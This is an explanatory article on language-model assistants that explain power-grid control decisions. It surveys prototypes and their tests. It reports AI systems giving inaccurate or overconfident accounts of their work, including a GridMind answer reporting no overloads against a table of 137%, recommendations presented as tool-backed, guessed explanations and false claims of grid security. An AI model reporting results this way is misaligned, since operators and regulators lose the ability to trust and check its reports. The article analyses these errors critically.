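# Language-model assistants that summarise grid control decisions, and the risk of confident errors

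## Control rooms, automated agents and language models

An electricity grid has to carry power from generators to customers at every moment without overloading its lines or letting its voltages drift out of range. Control room operators manage this around the clock, using software that calculates flows, warns of trouble and, in a growing number of experiments, proposes or chooses actions itself. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers and some grid companies have been adding assistants, built on large language models, that explain the software's actions and results in plain language. Such an assistant could be a real help to an operator on a night shift, but it can also state something false without any sign of doubt, and the operator may act on it.

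### A shift at the desk

Transmission operators run the high-voltage lines that carry power across a country, and distribution operators run the lower-voltage networks that deliver it to homes and businesses. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the control centres of both as still relying mainly on human operators, who receive measurements from the field through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

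Much of a grid operator's work is monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for transmission, requires operators to monitor power flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and load in real time. When a measurement crosses a limit, a short text message appears. Kelly (2024), in *Control Room of the Future*, a report for Australia's national science agency, gives the example "ALPHA STATION LINE BETA 500 KV OVERLOAD 105 MVA LIMIT 100MVA", which means that a line is loaded 5% above its limit. (MVA, megavolt-amperes, measures the total loading of a line.) Two months of records from the Australian market operator held 8.8 million such messages, or roughly 6,000 an hour. Most were notices from computers and communication links, and the control room's software hides the low-priority ones from operators. Operators can still face a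 flood of alarms, which Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory, puts at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Once the operator has worked out what is wrong, they choose a remedy. The European list includes changing transformer settings, switching equipment that supports the voltage, rerouting power by changing how lines connect at a substation, and ordering generators up or down (redispatch). Cutting off customers by hand comes last. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French transmission operator RTE, describes how operators choose among these remedies. They mostly explore options by hand, test them in a simulation tool, and rely on experience to know which are worth testing. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so the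 operator sometimes has to act on a forecast before the problem exists.

The control room then issues the decision as an order. NERC, the body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, requires generator operators under *TOP-001-6* to carry out a transmission operator's Operating Instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An error that reaches an instruction can therefore change how physical equipment operates.

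### Power flow, contingency analysis and the digital twin

An invented example shows the calculations behind these decisions. A town draws 150 megawatts (MW) over two parallel lines, each of which can carry 120 MW. The second line has twice the impedance of the first, meaning it opposes alternating current twice as strongly.

Power flow is the calculation of voltages and line loadings from a grid's layout, generation and demand. Here the power divides in inverse proportion to impedance, so the first line carries 100 MW and the second 50 MW. Both are comfortably inside their limits. (A real program also solves for the voltage at every node, and it accounts for losses, which this example ignores.)

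Contingency analysis checks what would happen if the grid lost an element, such as a line. If a town draws 150 MW through two lines and the first trips, the second has to carry all 150 MW, which is 125% of its capacity. Even while both lines are working normally, the town is one fault away from serious trouble. European rules class the grid as in the "alert state" if no remedy could bring the flows back within limits after such a fault. They require operators to run this analysis at least every 15 minutes. NERC's standard requires a real-time assessment, which covers conditions before and after a possible fault, at least every 30 minutes.

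Both calculations need a starting picture of the grid, and measurements alone leave gaps. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), a guidance document for operators, describes the usual fix, a program called a state estimator that combines the measurements with a network model to produce one consistent set of voltages. The tools sometimes fail to reach a solution. According to the same document, operators then rely on a neighbour's tools or on offline studies, and have to make sure that those still match actual conditions.

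A digital twin combines these pieces in a computer model of the grid, fed with the grid's measurements, on which someone can try an action before taking it. In the town's case, the operator might try starting a local 40 MW generator. The twin shows imports falling to 110 MW, which either line could carry alone. That result is reliable only if the twin is up to date. If the town's demand has meanwhile risen to 165 MW, the same action leaves 125 MW on the surviving line, which is over the limit, even though the twin's arithmetic was correct. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built an assistant on a twin of the Greek transmission grid, described in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. They acknowledge in a footnote that getting identical outputs from identical inputs does not make the inputs certain. Kelly uses the term more strictly, for a model continuously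 checked against high-speed recordings of real disturbances, which he presents as a long-term vision.

### Optimisers and trained controllers

An operational agent is software that chooses or recommends grid actions. The older kind is the optimisation program. Engineers write down a quantity to minimise, usually cost, along with the limits the answer must respect, and a solver searches for the best answer. For the town, it would run the local generator at 30 MW rather than 40 MW, because 30 MW is the least that keeps a surviving line at 120 MW. An engineer can see which limit stops the solver from going lower, and relaxing that limit by 1 MW would reduce the generator's output by 1 MW. Real problems are far bigger and messier, but the objective and limits are still written down.

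The newer kind is a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The program develops its own rule for choosing actions, rather than following one that a person wrote. It acts on a simulated grid, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself over many attempts until the score improves. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) notes that grids suit this method because a physical simulator can generate as much practice data as the training needs. RTE built an open simulation framework, Grid2Op, and ran competitions on it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reviews the 2020 competition, whose scenarios combined unpredictable renewable generation with sudden line disconnections.

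The winning entry of 2022 contains both kinds of agent. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, using a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. A controller trained with a reward based on accumulated line overload proposes switching actions, and a conventional optimiser proposes redispatch. When a line overloads, the system simulates both remedies and chooses the one that reduces the highest line loading more. If neither is enough, it combines them. On one simulated summer day, it took a switching action at about 8:00, when the most heavily loaded line would otherwise have exceeded 100% of its limit. It added a moderate redispatch at about 9:30, as the loading without any action approached 120%.

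The combined system had a survival rate of 82% in the competition's simulated scenarios, compared with 75% for redispatch alone, and it cut redispatching costs by 60%. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid. They also replayed the switching plans with a deliberately wrong wind forecast. More than three quarters of the actions still helped, but a small share left the grid worse off than doing nothing, sometimes much worse off.

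The trained controller cannot simply give its reasons, because training produces a large set of numbers that turn an observation (line loads, switch positions, the state of the generators) into a preference among actions. None of those numbers stands for a sentence like "the second line would overload". An engineer can see which action scored highest and simulate how far it lowers the loading. That shows whether the action helps, but not what in the observation led the controller to rank it above the others. A physically sensible reason that somebody supplies afterwards may have had nothing to do with the ranking.

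In *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, Butt and Schäfer (2024) attribute much of the energy sector's reluctance to use reinforcement-learning models to their opacity, and observe that even developers often cannot trace how inputs become outputs. They argue that an action to stabilise the grid has to convince the operator, and that somebody has to be able to investigate it if it goes wrong. They found 64 publications on explainable AI and energy systems from 2020 to 2023, compared with 4 in the previous decade, and judged that most of this work ranks the inputs by importance without giving a full explanation. Theirs is a short position paper, and the study it announces covers a single building with solar panels and a battery, so it shows that the problem is plausible but not how large it is.

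Butt and Schäfer want explanations in order to increase trust, but an explanation can increase trust even if it is false.

### RTE's proposal of 2020

RTE's researchers had worried about this kind of trust before chatbots were involved. Marot and colleagues noted that control rooms had responded to each new difficulty by adding another application and screen, leaving operators with dozens of screens and little indication of what to do. They proposed "hypervision", a single interface organised around tasks instead of alarms. Each task would come with its priority, the time left to complete it, the relevant background, and possible actions with their expected effects. The operator could correct the assistant, and the assistant could ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

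Parts of the proposal read today like a specification for a language-model assistant. The assistant should keep its messages short when the grid is under strain, and when it presents an uncertain result, it should give the probable cause of the uncertainty, such as missing data or a poor forecast. But the proposal left open whether people would use the assistant by sight, sound or touch, and it warned against building one that mimics human conversation. Its main concern was that persuasive recommendations would lead operators to rely on the system until their own knowledge of the grid faded, which could be catastrophic if the system failed. It insisted that responsibility stays with the operator. The proposal covered only the design. No complete assistant had been built, and the proposal noted that there was no standard way to test one.

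*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff of the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, describes GridOptions as the first tool to enter a control room. GridOptions is an optimisation-based program that presents evidence for and against several possible actions. Trained controllers, by contrast, remain mostly in simulation. Even there, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) gives them an advisory role, and a human makes the decision.

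### How a language model produces text

A language model calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation with the longer text. It learns these likelihoods from enormous quantities of writing, and further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. It picks up grammar, tone and technical vocabulary along the way, with almost no training aimed specifically at them.

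That procedure does not check the text against the state of the grid, so a fluent summary may be false. "After the switching, the line is at 94% of its limit" and "After the switching, the line is at 104% of its limit" are equally good English. The model will probably copy the correct figure if it is in the material it received, but if the figure is missing, the model can still produce a plausible one. The tone gives readers little help in spotting the error. A colleague who is guessing usually sounds unsure, but the model's tone follows the writing it learned from and the instructions it received, and technical reports tend to be written in flat, certain sentences.

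Mylonas and colleagues add that language models reason inconsistently about numbers, and cite evidence that they make arithmetic errors even after breaking a problem down correctly. Newer models make fewer of these errors, but even a model that calculates correctly cannot use a measurement it was not given. Several prototypes, including eGridGPT from a US laboratory, therefore connect the language model to a digital twin or a solver.

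### Reporting, explaining and recommending

People ask such an assistant to report what happened, explain why, and recommend what to do next, and it can answer all three in one smooth paragraph. For example, after an operational agent starts the town's generator, the assistant might write, "The agent started the generator at 40 MW at 14:05, because losing the first line would have overloaded the second. Keep it running until 18:00."

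The first clause reports the time and the output, which anyone with the log can check. The second clause explains why another program acted, which is much harder to check. A simulation can confirm that the overload would have happened, but not that this was why the agent acted. With an optimiser, an engineer can look at which limit determined the answer. With a trained controller there may be no such record, and the clause could describe the physics correctly but give the wrong reason for the decision. The last sentence is a recommendation, which can't be checked against the log because it needs a forecast of the evening's demand and a fresh contingency analysis.

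Designers mix these tasks too. In *GridMind* (2025), a prototype that connects language models to power-system solvers, the contingency-analysis agent has instructions to run the analysis, explain the critical cases and provide recommendations. In April 2024, Kelly saw promise in language models for searching and summarising records and for drafting logs or switching plans for an operator to approve. But he considered them a poor fit "at this level of maturity" for choosing the remedy, which depends on simulation, forecasting and weighing risks. Although the models have improved a great deal since then, a recommendation still needs those calculations.

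How much a mistake matters depends on who is reading and how long they have. Marot and colleagues describe an operator who sits down at 7:00 and faces two forecast problems. One, expected at about 9:00, has three possible remedies that can wait until after it occurs. The other, expected at about 8:30, has a single remedy that works only in advance, and the operator has a couple of minutes to accept or reject it. That is enough time to check one number against one screen, but probably not to rerun a study or question the reason given for the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, would do the most harm under these conditions.

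A shift engineer who supervises the desk, or takes it over at the end of a shift, has more time, typically minutes to hours. That is enough to open the log and repeat a simulation, if the assistant's text identifies the simulation it was based on. A regulator may have months. European operators who use remedies outside the standard list must report and justify them at least once a year, and NERC's auditors work from dated logs and voice recordings. By then, nobody can measure the grid as it was when the decision was made, so if the operator kept only the assistant's summary, the regulator has nothing to check it against.

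## How language-model assistants are built to explain grid decisions

A shift engineer or a regulator can check an assistant's text only if they can trace each statement to a measurement, a document or a simulation. Whether they can depends on what the designers gave the language model to work from. Some assistants search for records and summarise them. Others turn the question into a database query, or run a simulation and describe the result. A few choose the grid action themselves and then explain it. Systems often combine these methods.

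Most public information about these assistants comes from the people who built them. Their design papers are good evidence of what they built and what they intended it to do, but much weaker evidence that it works, particularly as the tests mostly use small standard networks and a handful of questions.

### Searching alarms, procedures and logs

In the simplest design, software searches a collection of records for passages related to the operator's question and adds them to the language model's input. The model then uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An operator who asks what happened at a substation after 14:00 gets a paragraph instead of several hundred alarm messages.

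The model receives only the records that the search found. If the search misses the one alarm that matters, nothing in the model's input shows that it is missing. The model also adds the words that connect the records. Suppose one alarm reports that a line tripped at 14:02 and another reports an overload at 14:03. The model might naturally summarise them as "The trip caused an overload", even though neither alarm contained the word "caused".

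*aLLarMa*, by Shah, Kelly and Tang, applies a variant of this method, GraphRAG, to alarms, network data and operational data. GraphRAG generally stores records as linked items, so a search that finds an alarm can follow the links to the line it concerns and the equipment next to it. The project comes from North Carolina State University and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation that serves utilities. The system runs on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card, or on a 240-watt appliance, so a utility could keep its data in its own building. The project's public results page links every figure to the raw log of the test that produced it, which few of the other projects do.

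SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool) comes from the US laboratory that developed eGridGPT. In Kroposki's example, an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The language model queries an alarm database, a set of operating instructions and other software. It then returns short findings, several with a proposed step that the operator can accept or refuse by answering Y or N. It reports that transmission lines are overloading and offers to run the power flow again. It also warns that an energy emergency is possible and supplies the relevant NERC procedure.

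The Y/N prompts leave each step to the operator, but they also put a diagnosis and a remedy on the same line. The first finding in the example is "Many substations' lines are down", followed by a note that no measurements are coming in and an offer to restart the link. The "lines" could be power lines or the communication lines that carry the measurements. The offer to restart the link suggests communication lines, but an operator in a hurry could easily think it means power lines. The alarm database would normally record the two separately, so the ambiguity would have arisen when somebody, or the model, put the alarms into words.

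### Turning questions into queries and maps

In February 2024, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *ChatGrid™* (2024) announced ChatGrid, a tool that keeps grid data away from its language model. The laboratory's researchers put data on power plants and other equipment into their own database. According to the American Public Power Association, the model has access only to the database's column labels, such as "capacity" and "location". When a user asks a question, the model uses these labels to work out what data to request, and the software shows the answer on a map.

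The researchers chose this design to protect sensitive data, but it also prevents the model from miscopying numbers, because the model does not have to copy them. However, the model can still write a query for the wrong ones. If an operator asks which plants could supply more power tonight, a query that sorts plants by "capacity" will find the largest ones, including those already running at full output. The map would show those plants accurately, but not which plants have power to spare. An engineer could spot this error from the query, but probably not from the map.

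ChatGrid's maps showed synthetic data from ExaGO, a simulation program that several national laboratories developed. In 2024, ChatGrid's researchers said they still wanted operators to try it and then hoped to build a version for real control-room data.

*Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) applies the same idea to measurements from a distribution network with a large battery. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the software validates the query and lets it only read data. The tests ran on a simulation linked to hardware and covered voltage violations, overshoots in reactive power (the part of the power that supports voltage), and how closely equipment followed its instructions. Read-only access protects the records from a bad query, but a valid query can still cover the wrong hour.

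### Following one question through a solver

Databases contain what somebody has already measured or calculated. For anything else, such as what would happen if a line failed, the assistant needs a simulation. GridMind, Grid-Orch and X-GridAgent all give the language model a list of "tools", which are functions in ordinary software with defined inputs and outputs. The model outputs a request for a tool in a fixed format, the software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. The Greek digital twin of Mylonas and colleagues works similarly, as does *Grid-Mind* (2026), a system for studying new grid connections that is unrelated to GridMind.

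Liu, Dong and Lian (2026), in *Grid-Orch*, describe the process in the most detail. Their system, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, offers 36 tools built around OpenDSS, a simulator for distribution networks. In one example the user asks, "What are the bus voltages?" (A bus is a point in the network where lines and equipment connect.) The question then goes through these steps:

1. The language model reads the question along with descriptions of the tools, and writes a request for the voltages at every bus.
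2. A separate program compares the request with the tool's definition. If an input is missing or has the wrong type, the program rejects the request and the model tries again.
3. OpenDSS solves the power flow.
4. OpenDSS's results come back as labelled data with units. Bus rg60, on the output side of a voltage regulator, has a voltage of 1.056 per unit, or 5.6% above its nominal value.
5. The web page draws a bar chart directly from those data.
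6. The model reads the same data and writes a summary that identifies the elevated voltage at rg60 as 1.056 per unit.

The user can also open a panel that shows each tool call, its inputs and the raw result, which makes the number easy to trace.

The check in step 2 catches a badly formed request, but not a well-formed request for the wrong thing. If the operator wants to know the voltages after a storm, but the circuit loaded in the session still has every line in service, all six steps will succeed and the answer will be wrong. Liu and colleagues also describe no automatic comparison between the finished sentence and the data. The sentence calls the voltage at rg60 only "elevated", although it is a violation because it exceeds Grid-Orch's upper limit of 1.05 per unit. The chart's coloured bands would show the operator that the voltage was over the limit, but somebody who received only the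 text might not realise.

Some information is lost before it reaches the model. One of Grid-Orch's built-in analyses reports a single combined voltage for each bus, although distribution lines usually have three phases that can carry different loads, so the combined figure can hide a problem on one phase. Another example in the paper is a 24-hour simulation whose overview reports five time steps with violations and a minimum voltage of 0.9608. That minimum is above the lower limit of 0.95, so the violations were presumably of the upper limit. A summary that put those two numbers in one sentence would suggest that the voltage had fallen too low, even though both numbers were correct.

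Liu and colleagues tested the system on a standard 123-bus network, using a cloud model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and a small local one (Llama 3.1 8B). The system found all 28 buses with low voltage, and its values matched those from direct OpenDSS scripts. The match is expected because the same simulator produced both sets of numbers, but it shows that the requests went through correctly. For some longer studies, they also fixed the order of the tool calls in advance, so the model chose only which study to run. They concede that the model can still pick a related but incorrect tool, misread an intermediate result or fill in a value the user never gave. They want engineers to review the output, and they leave studies with utility engineers to future work.

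### When one summary feeds the next task

*X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) handles questions that need several calculations in a row. In the paper's example, a user asks for the three most heavily loaded lines in a 118-bus network, and then whether losing any of them would break an operating limit. A language model divides this into a power-flow calculation, a search for the three lines and a contingency analysis. It sends each task to one of eight specialised servers, most of which run on pandapower, an open-source power-system program.

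After a tool runs, the language model judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the model writes a short summary of the result and stores it in a shared memory for the next task. The summary therefore serves as input to that task as well as an explanation for the human reader. If the summary of the search names line 76 instead of line 67, the contingency analysis will remove line 76, and the solver will return a correct result for the wrong line. The final answer would then contain real solver output from a real tool call, and the error would be two steps earlier, in the search summary.

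GridMind's designers, at Argonne National Laboratory, tried to avoid this by passing structured records between the parts of their system. The part that finds the cheapest safe generation schedule stores its results under fixed names such as "max_thermal_loading", and the part that runs the contingency analysis reads the stored values.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial that compares several of these designs, rates the verification in X-GridAgent as "implicit". The tutorial rates its own authors' system highest, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the description fits because X-GridAgent mostly relies on a language model to decide whether a language model has finished the task.

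### What GridMind's tests found

*GridMind* describes an assistant in which every number in the text is supposed to match a stored field. The model's instructions forbid it from inventing solver results, and the software checks whether the solver reached a solution.

The first part covers optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generation schedule within the grid's limits. The tests used standard networks with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses and six language models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. All six had a 100% success rate on the 118-bus network. This is encouraging, but the task requires little more than calling the right solver with the right network name.

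The contingency tests are harder to interpret because there was no reference answer. Each model had to name the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network and report the largest overload. Five models gave the same five lines and a maximum of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced line 6 with line 9 and gave a maximum of 165%. The paper suggests that it may have used a different approach or found stress that the others missed. But a solver should return the same overload for the same outage, whichever model calls it. The paper does not establish whether losing line 9 really produces 165%. If it does, the other five models missed the worst case. If it doesn't, GPT-5 Mini reported a wrong number through a system designed to prevent that.

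The appendix prints two of the system's answers in full, and they are more informative than the scores. In the first, GridMind reports that the 118-bus network has 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation, which is impossible because a working grid has to generate slightly more than its customers use. The language model flagged the 373.6 MW discrepancy and offered two possible causes, one of which was that the total had left something out. This was probably right. The paper lists 54 generators for this network but the answer counts 53, and the missing one is most likely the generator that balances the system. The solver's results may therefore have been correct, with the figure lost when they were passed to the language model. The warning deserves credit, but it came from the model's own judgement, and the software went on to run the contingency analysis without resolving the mismatch.

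The second answer covers 186 possible outages on the same network and reports no overloads. The highest loading it quotes is about 4.5% of a line's limit, whereas the results table gives overloads of 137% and more. Both list elements 6, 7, 0, 171 and 49 as critical, but the table calls all five lines, while the answer calls number 0 a transformer. The paper does not explain either difference. Different limits or settings could account for the gap in loadings, but an operator who had seen only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

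The answer also recommends adding equipment to support the voltage near three buses and adjusting a transformer. The contingency part of GridMind has four tools, which solve the starting case, run outages and report their status. None of them tests a remedy, so these recommendations came from the language model's general knowledge of power systems. But Argonne's public article on *GridMind* quotes Kibaek Kim, one of its designers, as saying that all numerical results and recommendations come from tested tools. The *GridMind* paper makes this claim only for numbers, and accepts that the model may hallucinate in its reasoning.

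### Models that choose the action

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the operational agent as well as the assistant. The system is built to clear voltage violations, overloads and disconnections in simulated networks. The model receives a description of the grid, a list of the violations and a list of permitted actions. It is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand last. For larger networks, the software summarises the healthy parts of the grid, so the model plans without some of the detail.

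The system tries the model's plan on a simulated copy of the grid. A validation step checks whether the violations are gone and whether new ones have appeared, and it undoes plans that make no progress. Once a plan succeeds, another component, the Summarizer, writes an explanation for the human reader.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on networks of up to 69 buses. Four of the models solved every scenario, but the two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63% and 44% of them. The researchers left the comparison with a conventional optimiser to future work. They scored the models' actions but not their explanations, although the paper presents the explanations as essential for operators' confidence and for regulators.

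One reason to want that score is that the Summarizer never sees the planning model's reasons. The planning model has to reply with only a list of tool calls, which prevents misunderstandings between programs but leaves no room for explanation. The Summarizer works from that list and the final state of the grid, so if it writes that the planner closed a switch to avoid cutting demand, that reason is a guess, even if a sensible one. Even if the same language model produced both texts, the second call has no record of what led to the first. Grid-Agent also saves its explanations as training data for later versions, which could learn and repeat a mistaken reason.

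A team using ExaGO, the simulator behind ChatGrid's data, takes a similar approach in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026). Language models repeatedly adjust a simulation and look at the result, which is work an optimiser would normally do. The team considers this practical for problems that are hard to write as formulas. It has tested the idea only on a 200-bus network and describes the system as a research platform for planning.

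A language model can also explain the decisions of a separate trained controller, as in the experimental system XRL-LLM. The model might receive what the controller observed, the action it took, and scores for how much each observation affected the choice, and turn these into sentences. These inputs give the model some evidence about the real decision, which the Summarizer in Grid-Agent lacks. But the scores simplify what happened inside the controller, and the model has to supply the causal links between them.

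### eGridGPT, from 2024 to 2026

eGridGPT combines several of these arrangements, and it is aimed directly at the control room. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, present it as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. It comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), which has since become the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Its purpose is to help operators who have to work across many separate tools while following a huge body of rules. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages.

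The eGridGPT design has eleven steps. The operator asks a question while measurements and contingency results stream in. The language model drafts possible actions, and a digital twin simulates them before the operator sees them. Only the workable ones go forward. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the twin runs again. Another filter removes anything that could cause serious disruption, such as disconnecting a critical line. The operator reviews what is left and makes the decision. Choi and colleagues keep a human in this role because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

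The twin checks the recommended action but not the explanation that comes with it. For example, eGridGPT might recommend starting a generator because the northern line would overload, when the line at risk is the southern one. If starting the generator relieves the southern line, the action will pass the twin's check, and the operator will read a false reason for a sound recommendation. The operator could then be watching the wrong line ten minutes later. The 2024 report calls for eGridGPT to explain its intermediate decisions, but it also lists the ability to explain its suggestions among the research advances still needed.

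The report's test was much narrower than this design. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks matching them. Choi and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to match the names within a minute. They then updated a planning model with the matches and simulated one event. The power flow on a major route and the frequency at one bus were very close to those from the control-room model.

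This work is useful, but it did not involve an operator asking a question. The report gives no error rate for the name matching, no results for recommendations, explanations or the twin's filtering, and no score on NERC's operator exams, which it names as the benchmark for the trained system. NREL's abstract calls eGridGPT an "innovative concept", which seems a fair description of its status in 2024.

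In 2025 the laboratory presented eGridGPT at a conference held by AVEVA, an industrial software company. AVEVA's session description (2025) advertised a fine-tuned model that runs on a utility's own computers and connects to AVEVA's PI System, which stores operating data. A slide from NREL (2025) shows a user asking how far the flow on a transmission path can increase. The answer begins, "Path YY can increase to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW", and gives the path's rating as 3,675 MW.

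The answer gives an increase from 2,453 MW to 1,224 MW, but the second figure is lower. The intended meaning is almost certainly that the flow can increase *by* 1,224 MW, since the rating minus the present flow is 1,222 MW. (The other 2 MW may come from rounding.) The slide may be a mock-up rather than real output, so it is weak evidence of how often eGridGPT makes mistakes. It does show that one wrong preposition can present the spare capacity on a path as its new limit, even when the numbers are all roughly right and an engineer would probably work out the meaning.

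In December 2025, after the laboratory was renamed, Kroposki's slides covered SEA-IT and plans to coordinate the digital twin and eGridGPT automatically. One intended use is to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes. Kroposki also raised the question of how to validate the AI's performance, and proposed doing so on the laboratory's ARIES platform, which can link software to physical equipment.

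In *Control Room of the Future: AI Meets Digital Twin*, Seong Choi (2026) showed a SEA-IT dashboard running on a local model in June 2026. He also listed obstacles to using these tools in real grid operation. Utilities' data are mostly confidential, which leaves little to train on, and the rules utilities follow prevent them from using cloud services. Extreme events may not resemble anything in the training data. Neither presentation gives an accuracy figure for SEA-IT or eGridGPT.

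## Ways a fluent summary can be wrong

Anyone who publishes an accuracy figure for an assistant like eGridGPT will have to decide what counts as an error. A wrong number is clearly an error, but a summary can also mislead an operator when every number in it is right.

### Five faulty summaries of one switching action

In an invented example, a trained controller changes how the lines connect at a substation at 17:00. Line A falls from 104% of its limit to 91%, and line B, which picks up some of the power, rises to 98%. Software then runs a contingency analysis of 40 possible losses. In 38 cases, the grid stays within the higher limits allowed briefly after a fault. In the other two, the solver fails to find a solution. It may have failed even though a solution exists, but it may also have failed because the grid would have no workable voltages after the loss, so the two missing results may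 be the worst of the 40.

A language model then reports on the switching. Here are five ways it could get the report wrong:

| Summary | What is wrong | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "After the switching, line A is at 87% of its limit." | The log contains no such figure | Look for the number in the log |
| "After the switching, line A is at 84% of its limit." | 84% is line A's reading from 15:00 | Match the number, the line and the time together |
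| "The controller switched because line A was overloaded, and brought it down from 104% to 91%." | The overload did not drive the choice | Rerun the controller with a different loading on line A |
| "Line A fell from 104% to 91% and is back within its limit." | It leaves out line B | Compare the text with a list of every line above, say, 95% |
| "The grid is now secure against any single loss." | Two cases have no result | Count the results against the cases requested |

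Software could do most of these checks in moments. The false reason takes more work to catch, because simulating the switching would confirm that it relieved the overload but not why the controller did it. Suppose an engineer reruns the controller with line A at 80% and everything else unchanged, and it makes the same switch. She then raises the voltage reading from a neighbouring substation, and the controller no longer switches. It was responding to low voltage, and an operator who believes the summary will expect it not to switch the next time line A is lightly loaded.

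The invented 87% and the stale 84% are both ungrounded, because neither comes from line A's measurement after the switching. The false reason is unfaithful, although its numbers are all grounded. The report that omits line B is also grounded, and it gives no reason that could be unfaithful. But it is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something the reader needs for the decision. Nothing in it would prompt an operator to check line B, which is two percentage points from its limit.

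The claim of security is too certain. It should have said that 38 of 40 cases stay within limits and two have no result. Calibration describes a large set of statements rather than a single one, but an assistant that regularly reports 38 results out of 40 as covering "any single loss" will be badly calibrated. An assistant can also be calibrated without any grounding. For example, it might guess loadings, attach 20% confidence to each guess and be right one time in five.

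*Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of how researchers grade summaries of medical text, lists hallucination, omission, groundedness and fluency as separate criteria. It counts a fact as omitted if a medical professional would have included it. A control room would also need to judge omissions by a standard from outside the summary, because a reader can't learn from a short, accurate paragraph about line A that line B exists.

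### Why models guess

Researchers have studied errors like the invented 87% more than the other kinds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such invented details to two stages in a model's development. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

Some of what a language model learns from text in the first stage of training follows patterns, such as spelling, and some doesn't, such as people's birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was told to answer only if it knew. The paper proves that a model fitted closely to its training text will make errors of this kind even if the text contains none. For facts without a pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear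 only once in training, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A power line's loading at 17:00 today is a harder case, because it does not appear in the training text at all.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often teaches models to guess when they should say "I don't know", because developers choose and tune models by their scores on tests that work like school exams. Suppose the model has no reading for line B and its best guess has a probability p of being right. On such a test, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has an expected score of p, so it scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

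Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the rule. They set the penalty at t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that they want the model to have before it answers. A guess now beats a blank only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) At the 90% threshold, a guess about line B with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.

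The same four researchers published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. One, o4-mini, answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

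One simple safeguard, tested on four leading models of late 2025, has the model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagree. With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error lost one point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

This account explains the invented 87% well, and it may explain some of the unjustified certainty in the claim of security. It explains much less about the 84% from 15:00, because copying a figure from the wrong row is different from guessing a missing one. A search tool helps when the record exists, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

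### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that Kalai and colleagues are wrong about the cause. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes the next piece of text and has no part that could withhold it. Its internal probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in writing, not whether a statement is true. On this view, rewarding "I don't know" only teaches the model another phrase, which it will produce where the training text makes it likely. They want a separate program to compare each claim with a structured store of facts and make the model abstain if the claim fails the check. They report that such a program blocked every false answer in their own tests.

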